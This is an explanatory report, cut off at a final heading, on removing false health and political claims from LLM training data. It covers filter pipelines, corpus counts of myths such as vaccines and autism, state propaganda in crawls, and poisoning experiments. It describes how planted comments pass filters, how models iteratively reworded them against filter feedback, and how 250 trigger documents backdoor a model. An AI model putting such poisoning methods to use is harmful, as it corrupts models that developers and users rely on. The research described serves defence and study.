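# Filtering Unverified Medical Claims and Misinformation from Language Model Training Data

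## What a training-data filter does and which claims it is asked to remove

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that developers collect mostly from the web. The web contains a lot of wrong, outdated or unproven claims about health and politics. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimates that one open corpus, Dolma, contains about 7,000 documents that support a link between 5G phone networks and COVID-19. Training-data filtering aims to deal with such text before a model learns from it. A filter is any rule or model that decides whether a piece of text stays in the corpus.

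Developers routinely filter web text to remove spam, pornography and gibberish. Filtering for truth is more disputed, because someone has to decide what is true, and that decision then shapes the model's answers.

### From web page to training text

A competently written blog post arguing that 5G masts cause COVID-19 would pass every filtering step described in this paragraph. Developers build most open pretraining corpora from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pipeline that started with 252.6 billion documents. Software first extracts the readable text and drops the layout code. Rules then remove pages from listed spam and pornography sites, pages that are very short or very long, pages with too many symbols, and pages that repeat themselves. A language detector keeps only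 English pages. (In FineWeb, another open corpus, about 40% of documents pass that test, according to *FineWeb2* (2025).) After these steps, 38.8 billion documents remained in the Olmo 3 pipeline.

The developers then removed duplicates. Exact copies alone made up 67% of the remaining data, and removing them along with near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion documents. If other sites have reposted the blog post word for word, this step keeps only one copy, but it doesn't remove versions they have retold in their own words.

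Two classifiers, which are models that score a text for some property, then assess each page. One assigns the page to one of 24 topics, such as politics, and the other rates its quality. Developers drop pages with low quality scores and repeat those with high ones. One example in the Olmo 3 report drops the bottom 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times. The final mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about three quarters of them from Common Crawl.

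The model is pretrained on this mix, then trained for a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material. The resulting base model can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training shapes how it answers through example dialogues, comparisons between better and worse replies, and rewards for good replies.

No one checks whether 5G causes disease at any stage of this process, but developers could add such a check at several points. They could add publishers with a record of false health claims to the list of banned sites, which takes little effort but removes everything on those sites. A content check fits more naturally after the removal of duplicates, when there are 9.7 billion pages to score instead of 252.6 billion and the topic labels already show which ones concern medicine or politics. At the mixing stage, developers could make doubtful pages rarer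 instead of deleting them. They could also leave the corpus alone and work on the model's answers in post-training.

The quality score mostly does not remove false or unverified claims. The quality classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used educational corpus, was trained on scores that a larger language model gave to sample pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reprint the scoring instructions, which award up to five points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing, and none for accuracy. They then had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while keeping the facts the same. Scores rose on average under all three classifiers they tried. For example, a customer review of chocolate tea went from 0.52 to 2.76. Between 5% and 7% of pages newly reached the score of three that is usually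 required to pass.

The Olmo 3 classifier was trained on chatbot dialogues and forum explanations as examples of good text, so its score measures a text's resemblance to a helpful answer rather than its accuracy. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) tested a rebuilt version of the quality filter for GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. It found no significant difference in scores between about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. Scores differed far more by subject. Among opinion pieces in school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points above those about food.

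*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of English and French models, is one exception. Its scoring instructions list "factual reliability" and credible sources among the criteria. But a small classifier trained on those scores then labels billions of pages. It processes at most 512 tokens of each, roughly a page of print, and outputs a single quality label that combines accuracy with grammar and the other criteria. It also cannot look anything up.

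Deliberately planted text passes filters about as often as ordinary text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated data poisoning, which means planting text so that a model trained on it behaves as the planter wants. They replaced the reader comments on real web pages with their own and applied filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline. Of the pages whose planted comments survived text extraction, 5.5% passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% with the original comments in place.

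### Why a model learns popular falsehoods

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, and training then adjusts the model slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. This adjustment does not depend on whether the text is true. If a third of the pages that complete a certain sentence complete it wrongly, the best prediction gives the wrong ending about a third of the probability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe this as "Garbage in, Garbage out", meaning that base models may reproduce the factual errors in their corpus.

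"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that a base model would make errors even if every sentence in its corpus were true, because some facts follow no pattern and appear too seldom to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, the base model should be expected to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives. Filtering can reduce only the errors that a model learns from false statements in its corpus.

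Language models may learn consistent errors more readily than random ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with the right solution and once with a wrong one, and measured how much probability the right solution received against all the wrong ones that could have been written. A model that copied the frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main test (86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) reached 59%, while smaller ones did not favor the right solution. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the best score was only 48.8%. The right solution did win out over a false rule of a different construction, so consistency is not the whole explanation, and results from arithmetic in tiny models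 may not apply to medicine. Still, a popular health myth seems closer to the consistent rule than to random errors, because thousands of pages repeat the same mistake with the same supporting story, so the errors do not cancel out.

### Removing text before training or correcting the model afterwards

A developer could let the model learn the myth and correct it in post-training, which Kalai and colleagues note does reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It is less clear how much of their influence remains in the model. In the poisoning study, Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over its rival, then gave the models ordinary post-training with no planted text. The bias shrank but did not disappear. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million parameters kept under 15%. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained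 models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and later on the true ones. The models relearned the correct facts, but their choices in a guessing game that depended on those facts did not recover.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue for acting before a base model acquires an unwanted ability, because later safeguards mostly hide the ability and a determined user can recover it through clever prompts or a little further training. In their tests, filtering the corpus was ten times more robust to such retraining than a leading method for making a finished model unlearn. Their concern is dangerous knowledge, which people actively try to recover. A partly suppressed health myth can resurface without anyone trying to recover it, so the argument applies at least in part to medical misinformation.

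A drawback of early removal is that mistakes take longer to fix. A page that a filter wrongly deleted stays missing until somebody pretrains again, whereas a bad correction in post-training can be redone in days. The Olmo 3 team spent about 47 days pretraining its largest model and about nine on the post-training that followed.

### Topic filters, truth filters and five kinds of claim

Rathi and Radford built a topic filter, which removes text about a subject whatever the text says about it. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a subject like weapons research. The filter worked very well. Their largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power, and it performed near chance on medical exam questions while its scores in other subjects held steady. But because the filter removed accurate medical text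 along with false claims, the resulting model knows little medicine and is no use to a developer who wants one that gets medicine right.

A truth filter removes text because someone has judged a claim in it to be false or unsupported. This is difficult for two reasons. The filter has to distinguish pages that assert a claim from pages that quote it in order to refute it, even though the two share most of their words. It also needs a verification standard, meaning an authority or procedure that classifies claims as true, false or undecided, and choosing one is a large question in itself. If the standard treats a question as settled when informed people still disagree, the filter removes one side of an open dispute, which from the outside looks the same as removing false claims.

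How easily that happens depends on the sort of claim. Five kinds matter here.

| Kind of claim | Health example | Political example |
|---|---|---|
| False: the evidence contradicts it | 5G networks cause COVID-19 | Police in New South Wales arrested 183 people for arson during the 2019–20 bushfires |
| Unsupported: nobody has produced adequate evidence for it | The Gerson regime of juices and coffee enemas cures cancer | A minister took a bribe, according to one anonymous post |
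| Outdated: it was right, or accepted, when someone wrote it | Babies should sleep on their fronts | Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister |
| Contested: informed people read the evidence differently | A daily glass of wine protects the heart | A higher minimum wage destroys jobs |
| Matter of value: evidence alone cannot settle it | The law should allow assisted dying | Sixteen-year-olds should have the vote |

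Even the arson claim in the first row needs careful checking. It comes from Facebook posts that Tian and Rizoiu studied, and its number is real. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with allegedly lighting fires on purpose. A filter that looked up the figure would find it in the police statement and let the post through.

An "unverified claim" is one that the chosen standard has not confirmed, and it may be true, false or simply untested. Existing datasets for checking health claims use different labels for such claims. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) lists one dataset that sorts claims into true, false, mixture and unproven, and another that uses supported, refuted and not enough information. A third has only real and fake, so an untested remedy has to be labeled one or the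 other. Finer labels do not determine which claims a filter should remove. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) applies two content-moderation policies to the same four medical labels. Both remove false claims and keep true ones. They differ only on unproven and mixed claims, which the permissive policy keeps and the restrictive policy removes.

Outdated claims are a different problem because they may have matched the evidence when they were published. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) defines misinformation about science as claims "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time". A 1970s page that tells parents to lay babies on their fronts was not misinformation by that definition when it appeared, but it is dangerous advice now. *Health misinformation*, a research protocol, concludes from a similar definition that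 the accuracy of information may change over time. The Olmo 3 pipeline keeps the most recently crawled of several near-identical pages, but this does not address old pages that were never revised.

Definitions of misinformation are hard to apply to contested claims. *Defining Health Misinformation*, an analysis of how researchers use the term, found that most of them mean falsehood or divergence from scientific evidence, and that they admit both are difficult to judge where evidence is lacking or conflicting. Some would defer to expert consensus in such cases, while others warn that experts are not always reliable. No such test exists for value judgments, but a filter meant to remove false claims can still remove them, because a page can contain both. For example, a post against compulsory vaccination may misstate a death toll and also defend a view about liberty. A filter that deletes the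 post for the false figure also deletes the argument about liberty.

### Precision, recall and the threshold

Precision and recall measure a classifier's mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged texts that the filter was right to flag. Recall is the share of texts it should have flagged that it did flag. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the filter acts.

Suppose ten pages mention 5G and COVID-19. Four assert that 5G causes COVID-19, and six do not. A classifier scores each page from 0 to 1 on whether it supports this false claim. The four pages that assert it score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. Among the other six, a fact-check that quotes the claim at length scores 0.80, a news story about people who set fire to phone masts scores 0.55, and a physicist's article on safe limits for radio exposure scores 0.45. The remaining three score 0.20 or less.

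| Threshold | Pages flagged | Rightly flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.35 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 100% |

At the strictest setting, the filter removes nothing it should keep but leaves in half the false pages. At the loosest, it removes all the false pages, along with the fact-check, the news story and the physicist's page. A common choice is the threshold that maximises the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here favours the middle row. Rathi and Radford set their filter that way for most of their experiments. They also found that, given enough pretraining, a weak classifier can still remove a subject effectively if one lowers the threshold and accepts the lost precision. That loss may be acceptable for a topic filter, since the extra text removed is some neighbouring biology.

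A truth filter is less precise on the real web, because the text it is meant to remove is rare. If one in a thousand of 9.7 billion pages supports a false claim, a classifier that catches 90% of those pages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 8.7 million pages correctly and 97 million by mistake. Its precision will be roughly 8%.

Whether a filter's mistaken deletions are tolerable depends on what the deleted pages contain. Deletions spread evenly across subjects and opinions only make the corpus smaller, but if they fall mostly on one side of the debate about wine and heart health, the model learns from a skewed set of pages, and a person who asks it about wine has no way of knowing that the others existed. Developers want a model that repeats fewer harmful falsehoods, which favors a low threshold for removal and a broad definition of "unverified." They also have reason to avoid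 training the model to take a side on open questions without users knowing, which favors a higher threshold and a narrower definition.

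## How much false text reaches the training set

Before filtering out false claims, a developer needs to know how many the corpus contains and what kinds of pages they appear on. Several billion pages are too many to read, so researchers search for particular claims or for text of known origin, and estimate the rest from samples.

### Twelve health claims in three corpora

The 5G estimate at the start of this report comes from *Diagnosing our datasets* by Furong Jia, David Sontag and Monica Agrawal. They looked for 12 disputed or debunked health claims in three open corpora: Dolma (2.3 trillion tokens), RedPajama (1.2 trillion) and C4 (150 billion).

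They turned each claim into a pair of keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and used a search tool to count the documents containing both. Many of those documents have nothing to do with the claim, since a long page can mention vaccines at the top and autism at the bottom. So the researchers went through the matches and picked out up to 100 in which the two words stood within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then labeled each of these as supporting the claim, opposing it, or unknown. The support ratio leaves out the unknowns:

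support ratio = supporting ÷ (supporting + opposing)

The estimated number of supporting documents in the whole corpus keeps them in:

supporting documents = (supporting ÷ all labeled) × (share of scanned documents with the words close together) × (all documents with both words)

Suppose a million documents contain both words, and a researcher has to scan 400 of them to find 100 (25%) with the words close together. If GPT-4o labels 30 of those 100 as supporting, 20 as opposing and 50 as unknown, the support ratio is 30 ÷ (30 + 20), or 60%. The estimated number of supporting documents is 0.30 × 0.25 × 1,000,000, or 75,000.

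The results below are ordered by the ratio in Dolma. C4 predates COVID-19, so a dash marks the subjects on which it has no pages.

| Claim | Dolma: support ratio | Dolma: supporting documents | RedPajama: support ratio | C4: support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy relieves arthritis | 66% | 330 | 54% | 95% |
| Fluoride in drinking water causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 56% | 75% |
| The Gerson regime treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 57% | 50% |
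| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 47% | 54% |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 | 25% | 44% |
| Ivermectin treats COVID-19 | 30% | 27,000 | 35% | – |
| Masks starve the wearer of oxygen | 29% | 390 | 33% | 0% |
| Chelation (drugs that bind metals) treats autism | 23% | 990 | 24% | 44% |
| Chelation treats cancer | 20% | 780 | 0% | 19% |
| 5G networks cause COVID-19 | 13% | 7,000 | 4% | – |
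| MMS, a bleach solution, treats autism | 6% | 120 | 5% | 58% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 | 10% | 4% |

The two Dolma columns rank the claims very differently. The vaccine–autism myth has by far the most supporting documents, but its ratio of 31% implies about 102,000 documents against it. Magnet therapy has only 330 supporting documents and roughly 170 against, presumably because few people bother to refute it. A topic filter that removed every page on vaccines and autism would therefore delete about two refutations for each page that spreads the myth, while a similar filter for magnet therapy would mostly delete pages that support the claim.

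The ratio measures how popular a claim is among pages that take a side, and someone must decide beforehand that the claim is false. The researchers applied the same procedure to a true statement, that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective at preventing measles. Of the Dolma documents that took a side, 17% opposed it, mostly with personal anecdotes. The ratio alone can't show that this 17% is wrong and that the 39% that reject the fluoride claim are right. A filter that sided with the majority would be right about vaccines but wrong about fluoride, the Gerson regime and magnets.

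About 97,000 documents in Dolma support the 12 claims, and three quarters of them are about ivermectin or about vaccines and autism. If the documents average a thousand tokens each, they make up around 0.004% of the corpus. The true share of false health text must be higher, since the web contains many more false claims than these 12. Still, text this rare is hard to detect reliably. At 0.004%, the precision of the hypothetical classifier in the previous section would fall from about 8% to below 0.5%.

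### How far to trust the counts

These ratios have wide margins of error because each claim had at most 100 documents, many of which were classed as unknown. If 50 documents supported or opposed a claim, a ratio of 31% would have a margin of about 13 percentage points either way. The ratio for vaccines and autism (31%) is probably lower than the one for fluoride (61%), but it may not really be lower than the one for antiperspirant (43%). The C4 ratios are even less certain. The 58% for bleach and autism corresponds to an estimated eight supporting documents.

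GPT-4o may also have misread some pages. Jia and colleagues compared its judgments with those of two people on a separate task, reading medical abbreviations, and found 98% agreement on 50 examples. They report no comparison for the health claims, which are harder to judge because GPT-4o must distinguish pages that endorse a myth from pages that quote it. When they looked at the unknown documents, they found mostly low-quality pages, such as long lists of terms. Many of these pages were near-copies of one another.

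The keyword search misses some relevant text, such as a post by a parent who blames "the MMR jab" for a child's "regression", which contains neither search term. It also counts every copy of a duplicated page, which inflates the totals. The corpora are now old, and the counts may not apply to newer ones, such as the version of Dolma used to train the Olmo 3 models.

The researchers also put the claims to models trained on these corpora, and found that the support ratio tracked the models' endorsements better than the number of supporting documents did, though neither tracked them well. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.28 for the ratio and −0.20 for the count, and with a dozen claims chance alone often produces values of that size. It is still reasonable to hypothesize that the ratio influences what models endorse, because a model in pretraining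 learns to reproduce the proportions in its text. If so, adding refutations could help as much as deleting myths. *Diagnosing our datasets* concludes that a claim need not be frequent to spread if too few pages debunk it, but the correlations are too weak to support that conclusion by themselves.

### Which sites the health claims came from

The researchers also sorted Dolma's supporting documents by type of site, because Dolma keeps more web addresses than the other two corpora. GPT-4o assigned each page to one of nine categories based on its address and first 5,000 characters. Most of the supporting documents came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Very few came from peer-reviewed research, clinicians' forums or medical encyclopedias.

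The same study found that filtering by kind of site would also remove useful text. It traced where the corpus explains medical abbreviations, which a model needs to understand to read a patient's notes. Research papers were the largest source, with a median share of 46% in one set of abbreviations and 33% in another, but the mix varied widely from term to term. Patient forums supplied 56% of the pages that use "BM" for breast milk, and personal blogs supplied 36% of those that use "trach" for tracheotomy. A developer who dropped all blogs and forums to remove claims about treatments such as magnet therapy would also lose some ordinary medical vocabulary.

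### Political text, counted by slant and by origin

Political text is harder to count in this way because most political pages argue for something instead of making one checkable claim, so researchers have measured other properties. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) sorted about 300,000 documents from the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, by political leaning. It labeled 4.2% as left-leaning, 1.5% as right-leaning and the rest as neutral. Neither figure measures falsehood, and filtering out either group would favor one political side.

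Researchers can also trace text to whoever wrote it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six linked studies. The first looks for Chinese government propaganda in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus derived largely from Common Crawl, and the later ones deal mainly with the effect on models. For the first study, the researchers started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 articles from both party and commercial newspapers, which they had traced to scripts written by the central government. The other contains 198,872 news articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping.

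They then compared these collections with the 189.5 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX. The project's companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, describes the procedure. Software splits each document into overlapping runs of five words, counts how often each run occurs, and compares the counts with those of every propaganda article. The score, called cosine similarity, is 0 when two texts share no five-word run and 1 when they contain the same runs in the same proportions. A document counts as a match if its best score reaches 0.2. The threshold can be this low because unrelated texts seldom share even one five-word run, and people who read the matched pairs generally suspected copying.

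About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese portion, overlapped heavily with state-coordinated articles. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.3% to 24% depending on the keyword. It was highest in documents about plenary meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

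Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had been copied elsewhere, so a blocklist of official outlets would leave most of the wording in the training data. Commercial developers do not publish their corpora, but Waight and colleagues found signs of the same material in commercial models. When given the first ten words of a distinctive state-media phrase, several widely used models supplied the remaining ten between 3% and nearly 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

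A match is evidence of where a text came from, not of whether it is true, so 1.64% is not an estimate of false text. A scripted article on a party meeting may get the date, speakers and resolutions right but mislead by omission. Some matches may also come from foreign outlets that quote a scripted article to report on it. The figure is better evidence of whose account of Chinese politics dominates the corpus, which matters more for the contested claims and value judgments in the previous section than for the plainly false claims.

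### Crawled, trained on, or looked up

CulturaX is a finished corpus, but some widely reported findings concern Common Crawl, the raw archive from which developers select text. In April 2026 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published an audit of Common Crawl that centers on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pages. *Pravda in the pipeline* reports that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

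The growth is striking, though 40,000 pages would be only 0.002% of a monthly release of about two billion. More importantly, DFRLab cautions that a page's presence in Common Crawl does not mean that any model trained on it. The Olmo 3 team, for example, discarded more than 95% of the documents it started with.

The lab tried to check what reaches the training data by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening of an article and testing whether it could continue the text word for word. The lab could not test Pravda this way because the network produced most of its pages after December 2023, when the model's data ends. Results for other propaganda were mixed. Llama reproduced almost verbatim an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model could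 not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

Common Crawl saved most pages from a Chinese operation called Glassbridge without their text, so that text could not reach training sets built from the crawl. The text appears only after a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl doesn't do.

Verbatim recall is good evidence that a text, or a copy of it, was in the training data, but a lack of recall proves little because a model can learn from a page without memorizing it. The audit's statement that training data "has already been compromised" therefore holds for the RT article and a few press releases. For Pravda, the evidence so far shows only that its text is in the archive.

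Common Crawl's archive may be shifting toward misinformation because reputable news sites are more likely to ask crawlers to stay away, which they do through a small file called robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Between 40% and 50% of reputable sites now bar Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites.

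Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured permissions, so the effect on any actual corpus has to be inferred. Crawlers can ignore the file, older crawls still contain the pages, and a developer can pay a newspaper for its archive. But a developer who relies on fresh public crawls and honors the requests will collect a smaller share of reliable news each year, even with the same filters.

A false claim can also reach a chatbot's answers without passing through training. Early in 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by too much blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two research reports on a preprint server, a site for papers that no reviewer has yet checked. The team thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the reports and stated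 in at least one that the entire paper was made up. By April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, answers from Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and answers from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini discussed it as real.

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, an interview with Rachel Feltman, Osmanovic Thunström attributes the chatbots' answers about the invented disease mainly to Common Crawl. That is doubtful for the first answers, which came at most a few months after the blog posts. In that time, someone would have had to crawl the pages, build a corpus, pretrain a model and release it. Copilot belongs to a search engine and could have found the posts by searching. Osmanovic Thunström also notes that chatbots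 take in real-time information from the internet. The hoax is sound evidence that chatbots repeated an invented disease, but weak evidence about training data. A pretraining filter could not have stopped a chatbot from repeating what it read on a live page.

### Following a planted comment through the pipeline

To learn what reaches the corpus itself, one can put known text in at the start and see how much comes out. Graf and colleagues did this with reader comments in their simulation of data poisoning. They worked on saved copies of pages and posted nothing on live websites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities: that a crawled page has comments at all (0.034), that the comment survives when software extracts the readable text (0.719), and that the page then passes the filters (0.055). The last of these is itself a product of three filters applied in turn. For 100,000 crawled pages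 the arithmetic runs like this:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | – | 100,000 |
| Page has reader comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 704 |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

About 0.13% of crawled pages would carry a planted comment into the corpus (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). The biggest reduction comes at the first step, because most web pages have no comments. The researchers also tried a filter for duplicates, but it made no difference.

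One test page included a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, yet the page's quality score was about 300 times the passing mark. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 reword false comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly increase the share that passed. The filters scored the whole page, so a comment of about 40 words had little effect on the score.

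Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% exceeds the share of Wikipedia in Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 corpus, which is 0.067% of documents. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the finished corpus. The 0.13% also assumes a comment on every page with a comment section. In a larger count, only about 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account, and restricting the estimate to those pages would lower it to about 0.03%. Protections against automated posting, which can't be seen in a saved page, would lower it further. These estimates also describe only one pipeline, and a developer that used stricter rules or stripped out comments first would get a different number.

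The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Much as with Glassbridge's empty pages, the content loads only when a browser runs the page's code. Advertisements loaded this way, including those for miracle cures, therefore rarely get into a corpus built from Common Crawl.

Many developers now also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. The researchers tested whether planted text survives this step too. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrased 300 documents paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Another model then checked for the planted claim, that one company is better than its rival, and found it in 65.3% of the documents. Strings of random symbols, which depend on exact characters, survived in only 1.2% of documents.

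This kind of rewriting removes odd-looking text and keeps most of what reads well, so a health myth in fluent English is likely to survive. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that Wikipedia's style alone raises a page's quality score, so rewriting may even raise the myth's score.

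## What false text does to the trained model

The 12 health claims make up about 0.004% of Dolma, by the rough estimate in the previous section. A developer can leave them in if so little text is harmless, but if it is harmful, a filter has to catch nearly all of it. Researchers have tested this by adding false or slanted text to a model's training data and comparing the result with a model trained without it. In one experiment, 250 documents were enough to change a model's behavior. In another, most answers became false only when at least 90% of the text was false. Much of the difference comes from how late in training researchers add the text and how much other training text covers the same point.

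### Very small doses in pretraining

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a popular open corpus, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but scored as well as untampered models on the usual medical benchmarks. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review by Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), puts the rise in harmful completions at 4.8% when testers used prompts meant to provoke them. It doesn't give the starting rate or say whether 4.8% means percentage points, so the size of the harm is hard to judge. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the same result without a figure and recommend datasets with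 more human-moderated content.

The dose was about a quarter of what the 12 claims already take up in Dolma, so ordinary web text may well contain enough false medical text to matter. But The Pile presumably contained some false health text before the experiment, so the experiment measures the harm of adding more, which may differ from the benefit of removing what was already there.

Graf and colleagues, whose planted comments we discussed in the previous section, also measured how such text affects a model. They pretrained models of five sizes on web text mixed with short questions and answers that favored Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. This planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They then gave each model new pairs of answers that differed only in which company they praised, and recorded how often the model assigned a higher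 probability to the answer with the planted preference. Models trained without planted text did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added.

| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.01% | Base model, 0.1% | After post-training, 0.001% | After post-training, 0.01% | After post-training, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
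| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

In the largest base model, a hundred times more planted text less than doubled the effect, so a filter that misses even a small share of the text can leave most of the effect in place. Removing 90% of the planted text, which takes the dose from 0.1% to 0.01%, would have reduced the shift only from 19.0 to 18.7 points. Removing 99% would still have left a shift of 11.2 points.

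The same percentage means more planted text for a larger model, because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. At the lowest dose, the smallest model trained on about 26,000 planted tokens and the largest on about 520,000, roughly the length of 10,000 short comments. This difference probably explains why the effect at this dose grows with model size. Brand preferences may also be unusually easy to change. There is no consensus on the web about whether Citroën makes better cars than Renault, so little of the training data contradicted the planted text.

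### Why a planted trigger is not a changed belief

Anthropic ran a larger poisoning study in 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each planted document opened with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. With 250 such documents in the corpus, models of every size produced gibberish when a prompt contained the phrase, even though the larger models had seen far more clean text. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

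The trigger was an arbitrary string, so practically nothing else in the corpus showed what should follow it, whereas a page that blames vaccines for autism competes with many refutations. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages can persuade a model that vaccines cause autism, and Anthropic cautions that it may not hold for more complex behaviors. A model with a trigger behaves normally until someone enters the phrase, whereas a model that has learned a myth may repeat it to anyone who asks about the subject.

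Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the amount of competing text directly. They took pretrained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on text about 52 simple subjects, such as which animal runs fastest. A set share of that text gave a false answer (a tiger instead of a cheetah), in the style of news stories, forum posts or encyclopedia entries. When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more the rate exceeded 55%. (The paper's abstract attributes the last figure to the whole range from 50% to 100%, which overstates the result at 50%.)

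Another 25% to 35% of answers typically matched neither version. If we exclude these, as the support ratio does, the false answer's share was roughly 10% when a tenth of the text was false, a little over 40% when half was false, and 80% to 90% when all or nearly all of it was false. These approximate shares are close to what a model would produce by copying the proportions in its text. They suggest that the support ratio matters, which the weak correlations in *Diagnosing our datasets* could not establish.

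If so, a filter helps only to the extent that it changes the balance between text supporting a claim and text refuting it. For the vaccine–autism myth, removing 90% of the supporting documents in Dolma would lower the ratio from 31% to about 4%. But if the filter mistook refutations for the myth and removed 90% of those too, the ratio would stay at 31%, even though the corpus would contain far less false text. The brand experiment is consistent with this, since little text opposed the planted text, and removing most of the planted text barely changed the result.

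*Layer of Truth* is a harsh test, though, because its models trained repeatedly on only the tested subjects. This training also damaged them in other ways. Early on, they could coherently defend a false answer, such as that helium has four protons, but later their explanations broke down into repeated fragments. Individual answers also tended to flip abruptly after a long stable stretch, so the smooth averages are little help in predicting when a model will adopt a particular claim.

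### State media and the language of the question

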